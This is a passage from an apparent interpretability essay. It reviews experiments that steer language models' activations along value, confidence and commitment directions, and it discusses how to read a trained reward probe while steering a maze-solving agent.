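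Raising a model's estimate of its chance of success might affect whether the model keeps going or starts again, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to succeed. So the model may still be using the estimate even if its answers don't improve.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found an effect of this kind in the language model Qwen3-8B. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model has to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They took the first paragraph the model wrote after discovering the rule, and subtracted the average activations before the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule from the average activations after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis.

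Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer that a partly finished math solution would succeed, and less likely to stop and correct itself. Subtracting it had the opposite effects, so the model uses the signal or something closely related to it. But when Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a user's list, the model did not choose that option more often. They interpret the direction as the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is.

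Xu and colleagues found the 1 percent of positions in a layer's activations that mattered most to their value probe and set them to zero. This lowered a model's accuracy on math problems from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing random positions left accuracy at 74.6 percent. In one of the four layers, zeroing the positions that mattered most to the probe hardly affected the recall of facts.

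This is strong evidence that the model needs these positions for reasoning, but weaker evidence that it needs them to predict reward, because setting a position to zero removes everything it carries. Xu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the selected positions might overlap with those that have unusually large activations.

### Changing behavior and then reading confidence

No one seems to have published an experiment that steers a language model toward a new target and reads a trained value probe during the same edit. The closest result is in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that propose an answer, write a word like "Wait", and recheck their work, often several times without changing the answer.

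They compared two steering directions. The commitment direction is the difference in average activations between a model's final proposal and its earlier ones. The confidence direction is the difference between proposals for which the model reported high and low confidence. To measure stated confidence, they had the model complete a sentence about its confidence with a digit from 0 to 9, and averaged the digits weighted by their probabilities. The table gives the difference between steering forward and backward along each direction.

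| Model | Direction | Difference in probability of backtracking | Difference in stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.72 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.09 |

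The commitment and confidence directions changed backtracking by similar amounts, but the commitment direction changed stated confidence far less. This resembles a mouse that heads for a new place while its value map hardly changes. The confidence direction shows that the reading can change, as real cheese does in the maze test.

The resemblance is limited. Cheng and colleagues measured backtracking and confidence with separate edits, choosing the vector and layer that worked best for each, so the two columns don't describe the same edited run. An edit could also change the confidence a model states without changing its internal estimate. And being confident that an answer is right is different from expecting reward at a new target.

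Jiang and colleagues gave 50 copies of a model a new target by retraining them to pick one preferred word from a short list. Before this training, the preferred word had the highest reading on the value axis in 21 percent of trials, close to chance. Afterward it had the highest reading in 36.2 percent, although nothing in the training referred to the value axis. A new preference can therefore come with a rise in the value reading, but another word still had the highest reading in most trials. Because the training changed the model's weights, this result is weak evidence about edits that leave the weights unchanged.

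An earlier experiment read value information from a model after editing its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple game of two left-or-right choices, in which only the second earned a reward. They found a feature whose activity correlated with the prediction error of a standard learning algorithm at 0.58. Turning the feature off made the model play worse. Setting it to −10 weakened the correlation between later layers and the algorithm's action values. An edit in one layer can therefore alter value information in later layers, but this edit made the model play worse and didn't steer it toward a new target.

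### Reading a probe during a steering edit

A linear probe on the edited layer is of little use because the edit changes its output regardless of what the rest of the network does. Suppose the probe gives a weight of 0.2 to the edited activation in channel 55 of the maze agent. Raising that activation from −0.5 to 5.5 adds 1.2 to the predicted reward even if no later layer responds. A probe on a later layer is better because a change in its output at least depends on how the network processed the edit.

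A probe on a later layer can still fail, because the researcher fitted it to normal activations. If two features always follow the same piece of cheese, one probe might put all its weight on the first feature and another on the second. Both would be equally accurate on normal images, but an edit that changed only the first feature would raise the first probe's output and leave the second's unchanged. A researcher could fit several probes to different samples of mazes and check that they agree during the edit. The probes would also need to respond to real cheese at the steered location, and the researcher would still need the control edits from the previous section.

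For this test, the researcher has to keep the probe as it was before the edit. Choi and colleagues instead update theirs at every training step, and it stays accurate as the policy changes. Xu and colleagues also warn that a probe may need updating after a large change in policy. But a mouse steered to an empty square gets no reward there, so a probe refitted to its returns with the edit in place would learn to output about 0. It would then predict the steered mouse's true return, and the reading would no longer show any mistaken expectation of reward.
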